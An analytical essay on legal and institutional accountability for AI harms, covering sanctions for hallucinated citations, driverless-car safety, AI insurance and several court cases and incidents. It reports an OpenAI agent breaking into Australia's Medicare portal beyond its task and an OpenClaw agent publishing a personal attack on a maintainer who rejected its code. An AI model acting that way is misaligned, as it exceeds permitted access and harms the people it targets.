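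Penalties were also unlikely to deter many of the people in the database. In 885 of the 1,492 American entries, the person had no lawyer. In Britain, 64% of the entries in barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) involved people without lawyers, and 18% involved lawyers and law firms. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers usually can't use commercial legal databases and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. A penalty can't make people guard against that risk if they don't know about it.

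Science provides a rough comparison, because researchers who cite nonexistent papers don't normally face a judge. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Invented references rose sharply once AI became widespread, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. The two counts measure different things, so they can't show whether lawyers are more careful than scientists. But the similar rise in science suggests that the spread of AI accounts for much of the rise in the courts.

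Some judges have raised penalties after concluding that lighter ones weren't working. One whom Rodriguez quotes wrote that earlier fines had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". But judges see only the lawyers whom the fines didn't deter, not those who read about *Mata*, checked their citations and removed the fake ones before filing.

The count began to fall in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether sanctions work either. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the fall, and thinks that invented citations are not a major problem, all things considered.

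Better models may not be the explanation. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't consistently fall. In that test, GPT-5.1 invented more than the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024. Legal research products could have improved without better models, since they can look up each citation in a database before showing it to the lawyer.

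Some of the decline may only reflect delays in recording cases. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), published in January, gave the total as 719. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves about 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added roughly 200 older cases since January. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

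A better test would compare invented citations as a share of AI-assisted filings in courts that punish heavily and courts that only warn. The record shows that sanctions have not eliminated the problem, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much they have reduced it.

Sanctions may have a clearer effect on what lawyers do after someone finds the mistake. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error were much less likely to suffer serious consequences than those who blamed others or gave misleading explanations. Smaller errors may be easier to admit, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a lawyer who knows how courts respond has a good reason to admit the error.

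Courts penalize lawyers and litigants, not the companies that made the tools. Vaquill found that 117 entries named a tool, and about 30 to 40 of these named a product sold to lawyers. One court told a lawyer who had used such a product that relying on a reputable platform was no excuse. The product's maker faces no fine under Rule 11, so its incentive to prevent fabrications comes from the risk of losing customers.

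### Driving: software with nothing to lose

Human drivers have strong reasons to be careful, because they can lose their licence, savings, freedom or life if they make a bad mistake. The software in a driverless car has none of these to lose, and the company that runs the fleet pays for the software's mistakes.

In December 2024, researchers from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 78 and 26 over that distance, so Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The differences were only slightly smaller when Waymo's cars were compared with human drivers in recent car models, so newer brakes and warning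 systems don't explain the result.

Waymo staff also published a study of crashes instead of claims, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in such findings, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates claims, so the Swiss Re comparison is more persuasive.

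These results are strong evidence against premise 2 if it means that an agent is careful only when somebody can sanction it. The automated driver can't be sanctioned, yet it does much better than human drivers, who can be. It doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, and its makers can correct a fault in every car. The threat of prison can't stop a human driver from getting tired or let them see in more directions at once.

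The same results provide very little evidence about premise 4. Waymo would have to pay for the crashes its cars caused, but it also needs permits from regulators, money from investors and passengers willing to ride. Any of these could explain its caution. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare Waymo with a similar fleet whose owner didn't have to pay for crashes, and no city is likely to allow one. Waymo also chose where and when to launch, and its record may not carry over to a competitor that uses cheaper sensors and expands faster.

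Evidence about human drivers is more useful here because drivers' liability has varied among American states. Under *no-fault* laws, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries, and injured people give up some of their right to sue. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states between 1970 and 1998 and found that these laws led to more traffic deaths, as premise 4 would predict. But David Loughran, in a 2001 study for the RAND Corporation, found no such effect on accidents. If the effect exists, it is probably small. Fear of dying in a crash gives drivers a strong reason to take care under either system.

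Drivers have a reason to be careful even without liability, because they can be hurt in a crash. A company that runs a chatbot faces no such physical risk. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the customer is the one harmed, so liability may matter more to the chain than to a driver.

### Insurance: exclusions, new policies and the record

Insurers could supply much of the pressure in premise 4 by charging careless operators more. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

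An insurance exclusion leaves the operator to pay for its chatbot's mistakes. A large pharmacy chain then has a stronger incentive to be careful, because it can no longer pass the loss to an insurer that never examined the chatbot. A chain with few assets escapes most of the loss anyway, and the exclusion leaves the injured family with no insurer to collect from. Some chains will switch the chatbot off. That avoids wrong doses but, like a surgeon's refusal to operate, it may leave people without help that would have benefited them.

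Other companies began to sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, but not for a single wrong answer. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. To price such a policy, the insurer has to measure the system's error rate, which many operators have never done. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started selling insurance for AI agents the same year, also audits them against its own safety standard. These policies are too new for their claims records to show whether the audits prevent harm.

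Older kinds of insurance have a longer, mixed record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples on both sides. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. They have also underpriced premiums to win customers, encouraged policyholders to comply superficially, and helped them avoid liability by hiding information.

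Trout tries to explain when insurance reduces harm overall, even though being covered tends to make a firm less careful. For this to happen, something must already be making firms careless, and the insurer must be able to correct it. A firm may be careless because it can't pay full damages, expects the government to rescue it, or has founders who are too optimistic.

By this reasoning, insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. Customers can punish a company for a dangerous product by leaving, but bystanders can't, and people are especially bad at judging rare disasters. Trout recommends requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer couldn't satisfy the rule with a *pure captive*, an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself,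 because it would then be inspecting itself.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit if governments made such insurance compulsory, though it did not fund the research. But the proposal for a single jointly owned insurer would not obviously benefit a small company with competitors.

Trout expects less from insurance where a product injures its own customers, because market pressure already adds to liability. The pharmacy doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because parents are customers but can't compare chatbots' error rates, so the market puts little pressure on the chain. Trout counts such ignorance among the distortions an insurer might correct.

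### Limits on professional advice

If premise 4 is right, companies running chatbots will restrict the answers most likely to bring a lawsuit, such as medical, legal and financial advice. Many have written such restrictions into their policies. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Some news sites reported that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health, but OpenAI said this was false and that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

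A rule of this kind may protect the company without making the chatbot abstain. If a parent asks about a dose and gets a wrong answer, the company can point out that its terms required a pharmacist to be involved. Providers of AI legal services do much the same when they call their products "self-help". A court may not accept the argument, but writing the terms costs far less than training a model to know when to abstain.

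Warnings in chatbots' medical answers have also become rarer, even though companies could still face lawsuits over bad answers. Sonali Sharma and colleagues put medical questions to language models released in successive years. The share of answers warning that the model wasn't a doctor or a substitute for one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Models had become more accurate, which might justify some of the drop. Competition might also explain some of it, since people prefer a chatbot that gets to the point.

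This doesn't show that liability has no effect on chatbot companies. Few people had sued over a chatbot's medical advice by then, so the companies may have expected to pay little for a mistake. Doctors have faced malpractice suits for decades, and they order more tests. If courts begin to award large sums against chatbot companies, refusals may become much more common.

It would be difficult to tell whether those refusals did harm. A wrong dose can lead to a hospital record, a complaint and perhaps a court case, but when a chatbot refuses to answer, nobody records whether the parent found a pharmacist, guessed the dose or left the fever untreated. Charlotin can count invented citations because judges write about them, but there is no similar list of people whom a chatbot refused to answer. The pharmacy chain could start one by telephoning a sample of the parents its chatbot refused and asking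 what they did next.

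## Court cases, incidents and interviews: who was made to answer

When an AI system does harm and somebody complains, the complaint usually leaves a record of who had to explain and who had to pay. These records bear on premise 3, that courts and regulators can sanction people and organisations, and on the conclusion that people and organisations must therefore be responsible. A handful of cases can show which excuses operators try and whether those excuses work. They can't show how often the law holds operators responsible, because harms that nobody traced to an AI system never became cases.

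### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could still claim a cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

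Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's main defence was that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, though it didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission".

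That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, although later accounts, such as *AI and Liability* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and stranger, because it would also have excused the airline for whatever its human staff told customers.

Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

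The claim was for negligence, so the airline could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. But it gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how it was tested. The decision therefore leaves open how much testing would have been enough. It also doesn't bind other courts.

The $812 award is a tiny deterrent. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers at a cost of $650 each, they would have lost $650,000 in total, but the airline would have paid only $812 unless others also claimed. Moffatt could afford to claim only because the tribunal charged $125, worked from written evidence and didn't require a lawyer. The worldwide publicity probably worried other companies more than the award did.

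### Google's AI overviews

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for a Munich publisher's name followed by the German word for "scam", which Google suggests after that name. An AI overview, a summary that Google's software writes from the pages it finds, appeared above the links. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices such as luring customers into subscriptions. It also connected the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

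The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

German law treats someone who makes a statement more strictly than someone who only helps to spread it. A search engine that lists other people's pages has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google argued that an AI overview was just another search result, that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, and that the text no longer appeared.

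The regional court rejected all of this on 28 May. In LG München I (2026), the judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it answered the question in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with its sources. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it.

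The court also considered what would happen if Google, as it argued, only had to act on obvious violations. The publisher couldn't sue the websites that the overview drew on, because they had never made the false statements, so it would often have no one to hold responsible. This is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described, and the court closed it by holding the operator responsible whether or not anyone there was at fault.

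The order was an interim injunction and awarded no damages. If Google repeats the statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time, or members of its management face up to six months in detention. The judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's convictions. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that Google will appeal, but overstates the ruling when it says the court denied AI statements any free-speech protection.

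Vetrugno lists three other German decisions that lean the same way, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He calls this convergence, which is premature because a Berlin court went the other way on 1 June, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm article. The judges thought users understood overviews as summaries of other people's websites, and that Google only provided the technical framework. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not a company's reputation, so both rulings can stand for now. The Federal Court of Justice will consider the question in an appeal from Hamm.

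Grünecker also worries that making search engines liable for every overview would encourage them to suppress too much. A search company afraid of injunctions could stop producing overviews about businesses, including those that cheat their customers. By the time of the Munich hearing, a search for the publisher returned a new overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a different name. This was better than showing no overview, since it removed the error and kept a useful warning.

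The number of other errors is hard to estimate. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by more than five trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The calculation wrongly assumes that every search produces an overview, but courts could not handle even a small fraction of that number one at a time.

Schneier's best argument for liability is that without it, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with AI systems, even ones that were worse at the job. A company has to answer for the mistakes of the writers, lawyers and doctors it employs, but it wouldn't have to answer for the same mistakes by an AI system. This supports the common argument's conclusion and doesn't depend on whether machines can be careful.

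Both rulings reject the idea that a machine, or nobody, is responsible, but neither settles how a court would divide damages between a chatbot's developer and a company that rents it, such as a pharmacy chain. Google was both developer and operator, and nobody in the Canadian case sued whoever had built the chatbot.

### The Medicare breach

Sometimes the operator is known, but it is unclear what should happen to it. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

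| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |

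OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or any personal information. But its email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it. For comparison, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions new Australian laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion.

OpenAI has met part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because it has explained itself to a forum and politicians have passed judgement. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new safety measures. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable". Bovens would count the public embarrassment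 as a consequence, but nobody has fined OpenAI or charged it with a crime.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney whose university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, told The Straits Times, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." But hacking offences usually require a person who meant to get in or knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in, and the agent can't be a defendant. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

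Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans to close this gap. Officials have proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. Prosecutors would have to show what the company failed to do, which is much easier than showing what somebody there intended. The government also wants a regulator that can penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules or being slow to report a breach.

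The second kind of penalty matters as much as the first. Nothing in the released timeline suggests that the agency knew of the break-in before OpenAI's email. A company that faces a large fine for every breach but no penalty for missing one has a reason not to search billions of old runs. A penalty for late reporting only partly solves this, because a company that never searches has nothing to report. The regulator would also have to require the search.

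### The backup driver in Tempe

A sanction can also reach a person who had little control over the system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

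Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and added a one-second delay before hard braking so that false alarms wouldn't make the car stop suddenly. The remaining safeguard was the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down until about a second before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

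Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

This outcome fits Madeleine Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone*. She argued in a 2019 paper that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly after the autopilot disconnected.

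Vasquez did bear some responsibility, though. She had a steering wheel and a brake, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Skitka's students missed far more events with a reliable aid than with no aid, so it was foreseeable that someone watching a car drive itself, alone and for hours, would stop paying attention.

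Punishing Vasquez could make other backup drivers put their phones away, but only Uber could restore the second staff member or remove the braking delay. When the company resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car and left the factory braking switched on. It is impossible to say how much the settlement contributed to these changes, because Arizona's governor had also suspended Uber's permission to test there and newspapers around the world had covered the crash.

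The night pharmacist could easily become the crumple zone of the pharmacy chain. Suppose she approves 300 of the chatbot's doses in a shift, with about a minute for each, and misses the one that puts the child in hospital. An inquiry that looks only for the last person to handle the dose will identify her, because she signed for it. The manager who decided that one pharmacist could check 300 doses had much more control over whether the error happened. By contrast, any detention under the Munich injunction would fall on Google's management, not on whoever maintains the overviews.

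### The OpenClaw agent

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular free software library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent from their own computer, and for over a week nobody could identify the person operating this one.

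*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as a case study. The agent had accounts on GitHub and X under a human-sounding name and described itself as "a scientific coding specialist". This disguise came from OpenClaw's default settings, which encourage an agent to develop a persona. When earlier automated accounts posed as people, somebody had usually set up the disguise deliberately. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

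The agent later posted an apology, then immediately continued submitting changes to other projects. An employee who did that would be showing contempt for the people he had apologised to, but the agent's apology was just another piece of text and had no effect on what the agent did next.

Shambaugh didn't know who the operator was, so he had no one to name in a lawsuit. In economic terms the operator was a disappearing defendant, and the threat of a lawsuit could hardly have influenced how carefully anyone set up the agent. The liability disclaimer in OpenClaw's licence, which Nguyen and colleagues give a lot of weight, wouldn't have stopped Shambaugh from suing, because a licence only binds people who accept it and he hadn't.

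### Many hands and accountability sinks

Nguyen and colleagues asked when accountability for AI is impossible, however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical jobs, 7 worked in law and 7 studied or managed AI's social effects. From these they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question. They then used the questions to examine public documents about OpenClaw, and found 17 of the conditions.

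Several of the conditions are versions of the problem of *many hands*, which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, and an agent also depends on the company that supplies its language model, the people who write plugins, the platforms where it posts, and its operator. One engineer in the interviews imagined AI developers copying an aircraft maker that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component."

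An *accountability sink*, a term from the writer Dan Davies, is a system structured so that nobody has to answer for its decisions. One could exist inside a single pharmacy chain. A parent complains about a dose to the pharmacist, who says that the chatbot set it. Her manager says that the chatbot followed company policy, which came from a committee that no longer exists. Both may be telling the truth, but the parent still has nobody who can change anything.

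Responsibility can become spread across many people simply because an organisation is large. But an accountability sink, an arrangement that absorbs blame, can also benefit the people it protects. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on organisations that exploit the lack of accountability by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence. Air Canada attempted something similar when it denied responsibility for its chatbot, but the tribunal disregarded the technology and held the airline responsible because the chatbot was on its website.

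The interviews also revealed a condition that none of the 15 papers had discussed. Many of the people who build or run AI systems didn't know that ethical and professional standards for their work existed. This came up in 20 passages, but that figure doesn't show how common such ignorance is, because the researchers weren't counting people and recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. Wherever it occurs, though, it is a problem for premise 4, as it was with the litigants who didn't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Another interviewee thought start-ups didn't care much, because large companies are under market scrutiny while small ones' wrongdoing rarely gets noticed.

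### Can accountability be impossible?

*No One to Blame* makes the strong claim that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions rule out accountability "regardless of effort". Part of this is true by definition, because Nguyen and colleagues define such an arrangement as one in which no available actor could explain, face judgement and bear consequences. No amount of effort can therefore produce accountability until the arrangement changes.

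They think a moderate amount has to change. A company can fix some of the conditions itself, for example by deciding who is responsible for what. Most of the others need new rules or different incentives, which are possible but contested. The only condition they treat as unfixable is a machine's inability to experience punishment or remorse. For that one they recommend making people liable instead, which is also the conclusion of the common argument.

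The score of 17 out of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because several of the conditions apply to nearly every AI system. The table applies five questions, adapted from theirs, to the OpenClaw agent and Air Canada's chatbot.

| Question | OpenClaw agent | Air Canada's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Could the injured person sue the AI system? | No | No |
| Could the AI system suffer from a penalty? | No | No |
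| Did anyone explain why it produced that text? | No | No |
| Did those behind it accept responsibility? | No | No |
| Did the injured person know who was running it? | Not for over a week | Yes, from the start |

The first four answers are the same for both, but Moffatt could find the operator and won, while Shambaugh couldn't and so had nobody to sue. Counting conditions obscures this difference, because in a count the missing operator matters no more than the agent's lack of legal personality, which didn't protect Air Canada from liability.

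Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their questions on only one system, and that they chose the most autonomous one they could find documents about. It would help to try the questions on cases where somebody was held accountable. If those cases also scored 12 or 13, the total would be little help in judging whether accountability was possible.

One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where you sue the owner and not the dog. In the OpenClaw case, the problem was that nothing identified the agent's owner. A fairly ordinary remedy would be for a platform such as GitHub to require a verified operator for every agent's account, even if it published the name only after a complaint. Determined people would evade the rule, but it would work for careless operators, who probably do much of the harm.

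### What legislators have done

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that the machine acted on its own. An airline sued there couldn't win by calling its chatbot a separate entity. The law still allows other defences, including that someone else was partly at fault, so a company in Uber's position could still argue that its backup driver shared the blame. The law also doesn't help anyone find an operator who has disappeared.

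The European Union has concentrated on manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect.

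The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Of the cases described here, only the death in Tempe involved such harm. Moffatt lost money, the Munich publisher's reputation suffered, and the attack on Shambaugh was personal. The directive also exempts free software developed outside commercial activity. This exemption could protect OpenClaw's volunteers, but not a business that builds its own product on their work.

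The child who received the wrong dose did suffer an injury, but the family might still lose because the directive treats software as a product but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column gave a harmful tip about applying grated horseradish to the skin. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is bad information too. The family could reply that the software produced the error, and that a chatbot that misstates doses is as faulty as a pump that delivers the wrong amount. If the family won, they could also claim against the chain, provided it had put its own name on the chatbot, because the directive treats a company that does this as a manufacturer.

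A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue for carelessness, including by operators. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output, so the victim wouldn't have had to prove the connection. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Claims against careless operators therefore still depend on each country's own law. Existing national law is sometimes enough, as when the Munich court ruled against Google under the German Civil Code, which dates from 1900.

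### What an operator needs in order to answer

A pharmacy chain that wanted to be answerable for its chatbot would need to have someone in charge who could stop the system, records of what the system did, and enough money to pay for any harm it caused, all before the first complaint.

The person in charge should be a named manager with the authority to switch the chatbot off without asking anyone. Nguyen and colleagues use the term *nominal responsibility* for cases where somebody is responsible on paper but has no power to intervene. The night pharmacist shouldn't have this job unless she can change how many doses she has to check. A company that names someone senior can still blame its junior staff, but a court or a journalist then has someone else to question.

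The records should include each conversation, the model version, and the model's instructions at the time. Moffatt won with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Munich publisher also relied on copies of what appeared on screen, but a parent with a feverish child is unlikely to think of taking a screenshot. Keeping records is not enough, since OpenAI had the evidence of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone looked at it. Somebody at the chain would have to read a sample of conversations every week, not only those that led to complaints.

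Records can also be used against the company that keeps them, which gives it a reason to delete them early. The EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence a company has, so a company that logged nothing would have little to hand over. A legal duty to keep logs for a fixed time would remove that advantage. It would also help careful operators show a court what they had tested, and such evidence might have helped Air Canada more than the defence it chose.

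An operator's ability to pay matters less for small claims like Moffatt's than for a child's lasting injuries. A large chain could pay for those injuries from its own assets, while a small one would need insurance and should check that its policy doesn't exclude AI. Someone who runs an agent from a home computer may have neither the assets nor the insurance, so victims would sometimes be unable to collect even with the operator's verified name.

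A chain can test most of this in one night. An employee could pose as a parent at two in the morning, report that the chatbot has just recommended a dangerous dose, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can find the conversation and turn the chatbot off.
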